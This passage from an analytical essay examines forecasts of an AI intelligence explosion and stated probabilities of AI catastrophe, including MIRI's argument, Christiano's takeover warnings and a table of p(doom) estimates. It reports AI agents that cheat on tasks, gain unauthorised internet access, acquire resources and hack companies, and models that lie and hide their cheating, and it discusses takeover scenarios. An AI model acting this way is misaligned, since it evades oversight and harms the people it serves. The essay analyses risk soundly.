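The date also depends partly on what people decide. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading AI companies. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Forecasters can't use data on research productivity to predict who will prevail.

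Forecasts can affect such decisions. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of chip density became a target for the whole industry, because companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast of an early explosion might attract money that brings the explosion closer. It might also frighten governments into a pause, which would help make the forecast wrong. Lifland and colleagues would welcome that, since they used their 2027 forecast to argue for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

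Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it, because automation gives too great an advantage for any ban to hold. If he is right, forecasters can ignore politics, but his claim is itself a political forecast, and it has no better reference class than the other forecasts.

### Before and after the singularity

Vinge's statement that our models must be discarded applies to the world after the singularity, not to its date. He described science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully and felt "an opaque wall across the future". He predicted the date of the singularity from the steady improvement of computer hardware leading up to it.

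Alexander quotes a similar argument by the economist Tyler Cowen, who says that no one who saw the first printing presses could tell how much they would change the world. Cowen's claim is about consequences, and a printer in the 1450s could have estimated when a second press would be ready without foreseeing the Reformation.

How well the separation works depends on the event. Everything that leads up to a Superhuman AI Researcher happens while people still do some of the research, so forecasters can observe it. Some of the research leading to a tenfold speed-up of progress would be directed by AIs, so forecasters have to guess at some of what lies beyond the wall. Vinge also expected the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved.

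He did not keep to his own limit on prediction. In the same essay he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, and he named human extinction as one possible result. He also used analogies, such as the ways people treat animals, to suggest what life might be like after the singularity. If we really cannot see past that point, we cannot confidently predict either safety or disaster. A probability of doom would then have much weaker support than a predicted date for automated research.

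### The case for giving numbers

Defenders of forecasting argue that people who make plans already rely on probabilities, whether they state them or not. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if an intelligence explosion came before 2029. On average, they are worth buying if the chance of that is above 10%. A government that refuses to buy them is acting as if the chance were lower.

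Critics can reply that the refusal reveals very little, because the government may doubt the damage estimate or have no money. A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any state of mind that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe. The researchers may just set aside a possibility for which they see no evidence. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends choosing whichever plan best survives criticism, without calculating probabilities. That works until somebody criticises a plan for spending too much on an unlikely danger, because people then have to discuss how unlikely the danger is.

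Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that numbers also make such discussions clearer. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and many people would act differently in the two cases. If critics insist that such a number isn't really a probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. The Cosmos Institute objects to using it in the same way. It argues that people should stop multiplying the number by the value of everyone's life if it is only a rough expression of opinion, and that the number has to meet a higher standard if it is a serious input to policy.

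Numerical forecasts can also be unclear. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They also think that a government restricting people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a number alone doesn't provide. Alexander would agree that a number can't replace the reasoning behind it, so he and they mostly disagree about whether the reasoning is good enough to act on.

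Subjective probabilities can be tested for coherence. Suppose someone pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if an intelligence explosion happens before 2029, and $55 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. They have spent $115 and will get back $100 whatever happens, so their probabilities of 60% and 55% can't both be reasonable. But this test only catches contradictions. As the Cosmos Institute notes, 50% and 95% are both coherent, and the test can't show which is closer to the truth.

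Betting adds a cost for being wrong. A bet on an intelligence explosion could pay out if both sides agreed on what counted as one, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. The odds might still mislead, because money won during an explosion could be worth little to the winner. One solution is for the skeptic to pay the person who expects an early explosion now, and for that person to repay a larger sum if none has happened by an agreed date.

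To settle a bet or score a forecast, people have to replace "explosion" with something they can observe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano did this in 2018 by defining a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Statisticians could check whether this had happened, but an explosion inside an AI company might be over before it affected the economy.

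Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones but warn that precise definitions often leave out what matters. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had collectively given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing such exams would be weak evidence even that AI could replace workers. Milestones from AI research, such as the share of experiments that AI runs without help, are more directly related to an intelligence explosion but harder for outsiders to check.

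### Forecasts that depend on policy

If the outcome depends on a decision, a forecaster can give a separate probability for each choice. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Now suppose governments are alarmed by the forecast, and the chance of a slowdown rises to 70%. The overall probability falls to 25%, but the two conditional probabilities stay the same, so the reaction to the forecast doesn't make them wrong. Conditional probabilities are also more useful because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker can't tell from an overall figure of 20% whether any particular action would change it.

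However, people can only check one of the two numbers. If governments slow AI down, nobody will find out whether 60% was reasonable. The forecaster also needs to define the slowdown in advance. Otherwise, both sides could claim that a half-hearted pause proved them right.

Conditional probabilities can also mislead about cause and effect. Governments might slow AI development only when AI was already improving alarmingly fast. Intelligence explosions could then be more common after slowdowns than without them, even if every slowdown reduced the risk, just as people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home. A decision-maker needs to know how a slowdown would change the risk, which is harder to estimate than a conditional probability.

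A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a related problem, that estimates of AI risk have no clear baseline. For an asteroid, it makes sense to ask what would happen if nobody intervened. The same question is unclear for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of improving their products.

### Uncertainty is not distance

Cowen also concluded from the unpredictability of AI that existential risk was "a distant possibility, just like every other future". Alexander calls inferring "it will be fine" from "nobody knows" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Taking "nobody knows when" to mean "not soon" is the same fallacy applied to dates.

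Suppose a forecaster's median for the explosion is ten years from now, with a 90% range that extends a factor of 3 either way, from 3.3 to 30 years. If the waiting time is log-normal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, in which 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln 3 ÷ 1.645, or 0.67. Two years is a fifth of the median, which puts it ln 5 ÷ 0.67, or 2.4, standard deviations below the middle, so the chance of arrival within two years is about 0.8%.

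If the forecaster becomes less sure and widens the range to a factor of 10 either way, it runs from 1 to 100 years. The standard deviation rises to 1.4, so two years is only 1.15 standard deviations below the middle.

| Arrival | 90% range of 3.3 to 30 years | 90% range of 1 to 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Within 5 years | 15% | 31% |
| Within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
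| After more than 20 years | 15% | 31% |
| After more than 50 years | 0.8% | 12.5% |

The chance of arrival within two years is now about sixteen times as large, although the forecaster has no new reason to expect an early explosion. A very late arrival is also more likely by the same amount. Someone who was confident that the explosion would come within 20 years should now be less confident, since that chance falls from 85% to 69%. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* makes the same point about safety, arguing that radical uncertainty should move both optimists and pessimists toward the middle.

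The calculation keeps the median at ten years. Someone who feels less sure might also move the median, or allow for the explosion never happening. But with the wider range, the median would have to move to 58 years to bring the chance of an explosion within two years back down to 0.8%. If the median stayed at ten years for the cases where the explosion does happen, the chance of it never happening would have to be about 94%. Either assumption could be right, but ignorance alone is not a reason to adopt it.

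Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Alexander says that someone with no information should answer 50%. On that rule, a person who knew nothing about the date would give 50% to arrival before 2030, 50% to the 2030s and 50% to "later or never", which adds up to 150%. Alexander thinks that people know quite a lot that bears on AI, so they rarely have to start from 50%.

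Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help across a range of risk levels, including negligible risk, and they don't claim that uncertainty makes AI safe. But they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on AI Snake Oil that uncertainty applies to both sides, so this claim needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which may be a good political principle but isn't evidence about how soon an explosion might come.

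### Ranges, scenarios and warning signs

Some philosophers and statisticians let a decision-maker use an *imprecise* probability, which is a range such as 10% to 40%, in place of an exact one. A government with that range for an explosion before 2029 should buy the $1 billion safeguards described above, because they pay at anything over 10%. It should refuse safeguards costing $5 billion for the same benefit, because those pay only above 50%. At $2.5 billion, the break-even point is 25%, which falls inside the range, so the range doesn't settle the decision. The government then needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case or preferring steps that it can reverse.

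Giving a range of probabilities instead of a single figure shows which decisions depend on the disputed number and avoids some false precision. A forecaster who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally believable could report the median of 1% or the mean of 3.7%, and the usual scoring rules reward the mean. A reader who saw only one of these figures wouldn't know how unsure the forecaster was.

Alexander thinks probabilities don't need to convey this. He points out that the probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin with an unknown bias. But if each coin comes up heads five times in a row, the chance of heads on the next flip is still 50% for the fair coin, while for the other it rises to 86%, assuming every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. Someone deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence needs to know which kind of 50% they have. A forecaster who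 gives a range can make it so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong, but then it is useless to everyone else.

Scenario planning doesn't require probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to plans for a conflict over Taiwan, which governments prepare even if they think a conflict unlikely. Vinge came to present his own idea, the singularity, as a scenario, and his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* lists it with others, including one in which hardware and software reach an equilibrium. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends robust decision making, in which planners look for options that work acceptably in many futures.

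Scenarios are good at exposing weak plans. The blogger thezvi rejects any plan that needs more time than an intelligence explosion in 2027 would allow, and any plan that depends on an explosion in 2027 and has no fallback if it comes later. But scenarios don't show how a government should divide its budget between the two cases. Planners also rely on probability when they choose which scenarios to study. They leave out an alien landing, which would have enormous consequences, because they think it too unlikely. Probabilities also leave a record of who was right, which scenarios don't. The summary of *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a post by a product manager at Metaculus, treats probabilities as a complement to scenarios.

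Decision-makers can agree in advance on warning signs, meaning evidence that would make them act or reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. A government that uses warning signs doesn't have to commit to a date, and it can prepare expensive measures without using them too early. But a sign may appear too late, or people may disagree about whether it has appeared.

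Anthropic's experience shows how such an argument can arise. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set a line at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development much more closely. In August 2026 it said it had not reached the line. After METR's investigation, METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, said that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed it.

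Whether Anthropic has passed the 2-fold threshold depends on whether it counts all of the acceleration (about 2-fold) or only the part due to AI (about 1.7-fold), and on how it treats METR's range of 1.3 to 3. It can wait if the whole range must exceed 2, but it should already have acted if only the top must. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report where it stands against its own policy, so the company that would bear the burden of acting will also judge whether it has to.

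Sarma and colleagues advise against treating warning signs as automatic triggers for a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They prefer to use the signs to structure regular reviews, because nobody can foresee the right response in every situation. Reviews keep decision-makers flexible but also let them postpone action each time a sign appears, while an automatic rule might make them act on a false alarm. The better choice depends on whether an unnecessary pause would do more harm than a late one, and on how quickly AI would improve during a review.

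## Confident predictions of doom and the demand for error bars

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, expects recursive self-improvement within a year. But he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan argues that no single AI could take over, because many AIs will compete with each other and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

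P(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, depends on how likely they think AI is to become powerful enough to cause one, and how likely they think a catastrophe is if it does. The growth law, time horizons and productivity surveys are mainly relevant to the first judgement. When Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the explosion, Patel noted that they also disagreed about how AIs would treat people if they far outnumbered and outthought them. They disagreed partly about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

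People also use "doom" for different events. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who found such statements confusing, because some people mean extinction and others mean a gradual loss of influence. People could lose control years before anyone died, or without anyone dying, so Lifland's worry isn't directly comparable to a probability of extinction.

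### Near certainty about the outcome

The best-known confident prediction of doom comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The title is a conditional claim about any group that builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped.

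Both men also helped to write MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which is much vaguer about the date than about the outcome. MIRI doesn't rule out AI that surpasses every human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. But *The Problem* says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

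They reach this conclusion through four claims:

- AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and in the game of Go, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.
- A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, because a system that can carry out long, difficult projects has to keep steering towards a result.
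- Those goals will very likely be wrong. Training rewards certain behaviour, but it doesn't let developers choose the aims behind it.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly, because it could use the resources people need and would have reason to stop them from interfering.

The book also contains a story about how the disaster might happen, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the story is only an example. The authors think governments can still prevent the disaster by stopping everyone from building superintelligence.

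Yudkowsky has gone further in conversation. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, a reporter recalls him putting the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. That figure is the chance that someone builds superintelligence in the reporter's lifetime multiplied by the chance that it would then kill the reporter, so each must be at least 99.5%. Yudkowsky would have to be almost certain both that governments will fail to stop the technology and of what it would do. The first is a political forecast, and the four claims about AI don't support it.

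Yudkowsky's record is a reason not to accept such a number on his authority. Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that an overconfident person can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve his prediction about AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat on tasks, gain internet access and acquire resources. These incidents support the claim that training can produce aims nobody intended. The agents went on to hack other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, which means OpenAI had failed to contain them. But they were not superintelligent, so the incidents are weaker evidence that a superintelligence with such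 aims would be deadly.

### Warnings with conditions attached

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, gave three public lectures in November 2026. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, with anyone trying to stop them as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it.

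He then explained that exact figures have little support. He knows of no quantitative model or reference class that could show whether the risk is 10% or 50%, so every number is someone's opinion. His own estimate is "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes precautions will lower the real risk, but he still expects it to be exceptionally high.

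Christiano gave figures for a shorter period in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. Without a slowdown, he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year. If superintelligence then had a 50% chance of leading to a takeover, the risk for the year would be about 17%, so his figures are roughly consistent.

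The two halves of that calculation rest on different evidence. On the speed of progress, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thought AI's advances in mathematics in October had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in AI research. On the danger, he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better.

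His estimate of the danger seems to have changed less than his dates. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which he already spoke of roughly a 50-50 chance of catastrophe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in fairly gradual progress. He now says his most obvious mistake was expecting AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

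Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, based her warning on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if computing power grew no faster than before, software progress must have become two to three times as fast. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers must have become four to nine times as productive. She raises this estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and adds that much more or much less is plausible.

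If such gains keep compounding, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as expecting the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization". Her claim is about ability and leaves open whether the systems would want to do so. She had not seen the unredacted report and was giving her own opinion.

Mother Jones also points out that Cotra and Christiano are married and belong to a small community, most of which expects extreme risks in a few years rather than months. Their warnings are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence. The magazine adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

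### Estimates from zero to 99.99%

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several well-known estimates. The table adds Yudkowsky's, the median answer from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, and two from debates with Shapira.

| Who | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI killing the reporter he was talking to |
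| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Doom |
| Median AI researcher in 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Noah Smith, economist, earlier in 2026 | 0.1% | Total extinction |
| Prakash Narayanan | 0% | Doom by 2050 |

Hinton himself called such estimates wild guesses based on gut feeling. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

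### Multiplying the steps

The argument for doom needs all four of MIRI's claims to be true. Suppose a reader gives a 70% probability to each of the first three and 80% to the last. The chance that all four are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.27

So a reader who finds every step likely should still think the conclusion is probably false. This is easy to miss because people tend to treat a likely step as settled once they move on to the next. Critics therefore suspect that confident predictions of doom hide a lot of uncertainty.

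The reader is unlikely to know that a step deserves exactly 70%. If anything from 50% to 90% seems reasonable for each of the first three steps, and anything from 60% to 95% for the last, then multiplying the four probabilities can give anything from about 8% to about 69%.

These extremes overstate the uncertainty if the errors in the four judgements are independent. The result can be as low as 8% only if the reader has overestimated all four steps by as much as the ranges allow, which would then be very unlikely. The table assumes that every value within a range is equally likely.

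| How the four errors are related | Middle 90% of results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15% to 42% | 27% |
| All high or all low together | 9% to 64% | 30% |

When the errors are correlated, they no longer cancel out, so the range becomes much wider. The average also rises slightly, because high values now multiply other high values. The wider range is probably more realistic, because someone who wrongly imagines future AI as a single-minded planner will overestimate both its tendency to pursue goals and the danger of those goals.

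The claims may also depend on each other. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. If the reader judged each claim separately, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from zero to 70%. It would be 70% if the first three were always true or false together and the fourth was true whenever they were true.

### Sempere's doubts

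The forecaster Nuño Sempere takes AI risk seriously but thinks something has gone wrong when people treat catastrophe as almost certain. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he estimates a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI will be feasible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. If both figures cover the same period and doom requires such AI, they imply about a 25% chance of doom once it is feasible and affordable.

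Sempere distrusts long arguments built from imperfect concepts. Many of the original arguments about AI risk imagined an ideal reasoning machine or a program that rewrites itself, and neither is much like today's neural networks. Some of the worries may still apply, but he doesn't know which. He accepts that an *arbitrarily* intelligent machine would be dangerous, but doubts that we can learn much from this about the systems of the next few decades. Their dangers might appear earlier in a milder form, while people could still respond.

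He also worries that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, while nobody has worked as hard on the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A newcomer who compares the published arguments will therefore find one side better prepared, just as a religion's full-time defenders can answer most objections from casual critics. A member of Sempere's forecasting group pointed out that supporters of evolution once had the same advantage over creationists, so the better-prepared side may also be right.

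Sempere also describes social pressure. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of this community lives, often come to think AI risk is higher. They may have heard better arguments there, but isolating people from their usual surroundings also makes them more likely to accept false beliefs. He helped at a rationality camp for young people and disliked how far the organisers would go to persuade them. He admits that his essay is largely a reaction to views he encountered between 2016 and 2019, and that his doubts might be rationalisations too.

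Selection and social pressure are reasons to trust the community's confidence less, but they don't show that any step in the argument for doom is false. They can also apply to the other side, since AI companies profit if people think the risk is low.

Sempere suggests allowing for the chance that an argument's concepts are unsound, just as a forecaster can allow for the chance that the growth law is wrong. Suppose an argument gives an 80% chance of doom, a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that its concepts are sound, and the risk is 5% if they aren't. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. To reach 95% overall, the reader would need to be almost sure of both the concepts and the conclusion. Sempere suspects that the most confident people skip this adjustment.

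### Replies to the critics

A common reply is that a critic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps, and the number of steps is partly a matter of taste. deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, lists four developments that doom requires: AI must be able to improve itself, become superintelligent, acquire intentions and want to destroy humanity. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, counts three open questions. If a reader split each of MIRI's four claims in two and gave both halves the original probability, the result would fall from 27% to 8% with no new evidence about AI. To keep a 70% step at 70%, its two halves should average about 84%, but people rarely make that correction.

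The same method can produce a high estimate of risk. Suppose that people will survive superintelligence only if they notice the danger, agree to slow down, enforce the agreement and find a reliable way to control AI. With the same probabilities of 70%, 70%, 70% and 80%, the chance of survival is 27% and the chance of doom is 73%. So a low product is not evidence by itself, and a critic has to explain why doom, rather than survival, is the outcome that needs many things to happen.

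Sempere reports that Soares called a well-known step-by-step estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith biased for this kind of reason. Sempere felt pressure from those around him to accept this completely, but he preferred to give some probability to the method being biased and some to doom really requiring several separate things to go wrong. That seems right, because the objection explains how a step-by-step estimate can mislead but not how many steps this one should have.

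Defenders of a high estimate also argue that several routes lead to the same disaster. Three routes with a 27% chance each would give a total risk of about 61% if they were independent, but the routes people describe are not. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* discusses a bioweapon, self-replicating machines, and an AI that behaves well until people depend on it for everything. All three require a superintelligence with harmful goals. If the routes share the first three steps of the chain and differ only in the last, the total can't exceed 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, no matter how many routes there are.

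Identifying more ways for a hostile superintelligence to win therefore helps answer someone who doubts that it could, but not someone who doubts that it would be hostile. The same reasoning applies to ways of making AI safe. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%, but if they would all fail for the same reason, it would stay at 40%.

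Another reply is that one can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will happen. Astral Codex Ten points out that most people believe the CIA could kill them if it wanted to, and that they wouldn't feel safe after finding a defense against one particular method. This is a good answer to critics who demand an exact plan and then reject the whole danger because of a flaw in it. But the example assumes an opponent that is far stronger than the person and wants them dead, and both assumptions are in dispute for AI.

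Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes escaped AI agents seriously but thinks that seizing military power is much harder than the AI safety community supposes. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, shares many of Christiano's fears but questions whether an AI would be hostile. He lists ways in which an AI that had seized control of its own scoring might still do little harm. It could be satisfied with its high score or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

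Those who worry about doom reply that a confident dismissal needs as much justification as a confident prediction of doom. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes an experiment in which people estimated how many numbers were in the Boston phone book. They gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer, but they were wrong 40% of the time. If people are this overconfident about a phone book, nobody should claim only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about the future of AI.

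This reply is strongest against Narayanan's zero. By the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero, and he told Shapira that he expects incidents far crazier than the attack on Hugging Face. The reply is weak against an estimate of 5%, which isn't especially confident. The reply also applies to Yudkowsky. Someone who is 99.5% sure should be wrong only once in two hundred such predictions, and people who are wrong 40% of the time when they expect 2% shouldn't be that sure without exceptional evidence. The two sides disagree about whether the four claims amount to such evidence.

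### Putting an error bar on a probability

A range of dates can be checked against the date when an event happens. A range around the probability of doom can't be checked this way, because doom will either happen or not, and neither outcome would fall inside or outside a range of percentages. A forecaster who says "20%, give or take 10 points" therefore needs to explain what the 10 points measure.

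Error bars could measure disagreement between experts. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) listed its members' estimates of the chance of a disaster from an unexpected cause, which were 30%, 20%, 20% and 15%. It also gave the range and said it had combined the estimates into a figure of 21% using the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. An ordinary average also gives 21%.

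The method used to combine estimates of the probability of doom can greatly change the result. If four people say 0.1%, 10%, 50% and 99.5%, the geometric mean is 8%, the median is 30% and the ordinary average is 40%. Any one of these figures alone would hide how widely the four estimates differ.

The range could instead show how much one person's estimate depends on assumptions. In the chain of four claims, this range was 15% to 42% with independent errors. Hinton's estimate also depends on assumptions. He usually puts the risk at 10–20%, but MIRI quotes him as saying in 2024 that it was more than 50%. The higher figure was his own impression, which he lowered to allow for people who disagreed with him. Readers can't interpret the 10–20% without knowing how much weight he gave their opinions.

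Third, the range may show how far new evidence would move the estimate. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 20%. One thinks next year's safety tests have a one in four chance of raising that figure to 50% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 10%. The other expects to stay at 20% whatever the results. Only the first has a reason to pay for the tests, or to wait for their results if waiting is safe.

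Noah Smith raised his estimate from 0.1% after seeing what AI agents could do because, as he told Shapira, he now expects extreme intelligence to arrive before stable goals. Nobody could have told from the 0.1% alone how easily his estimate would change.

These three kinds of range can differ widely for the same forecast. Experts who all rely on one weak argument may agree closely even though a small change in its assumptions would change all their forecasts. Someone may also be very unsure of the assumptions but expect no useful evidence for years.

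### Stating a risk that others can use

People who agree can even give estimates as different as 95% and 5%. Suppose two people think there is a 5% chance that someone will build superintelligence before 2030, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if so. One reports the conditional probability, 95%, while the other multiplies the two and reports about 5%. Newspapers could present them as opposites. Another person might also say 5%, but because they think superintelligence is certain and unlikely to kill everyone, and that person would want quite different policies.

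| | Christiano | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that people can't stop | Everyone dies | All humans die |
| Deadline | One year, and three years | None | 2050 |
| Condition | Full speed, or with precautions | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods | None |
| Chance | Well over 10% within a year, and about even odds in the end, at full speed | Nearly certain | Zero |

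Christiano's statement is the most useful of the three for a government because it separates the risk at full speed from the risk with precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares state their condition clearly, but to judge how urgent the problem is, a government would also need their probability that someone will meet that condition by a given date.

A well-stated estimate doesn't have to be long. A forecaster might write:

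"If nobody deliberately slows AI down, I put the chance that AI systems take control from people before 2030 at 15%. I get this by multiplying a 50% chance of superintelligence by then by a 30% chance of a takeover if it arrives. Reasonable people could put the chance of a takeover given superintelligence anywhere from 10% to 60%, which would make the total 5% to 30%. If new models stopped cheating even when they thought nobody was watching, I would lower my estimate to about 8%. If they became better at hiding their cheating, I would raise it to about 25%."

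The numbers are invented, and a forecaster could still get all of them wrong. But a reader who thinks a takeover is only 10% likely after superintelligence can calculate that the total should be 5%, and dispute that one step without rejecting the rest. The forecaster and the reader will also know which test results to look for when the next models arrive.
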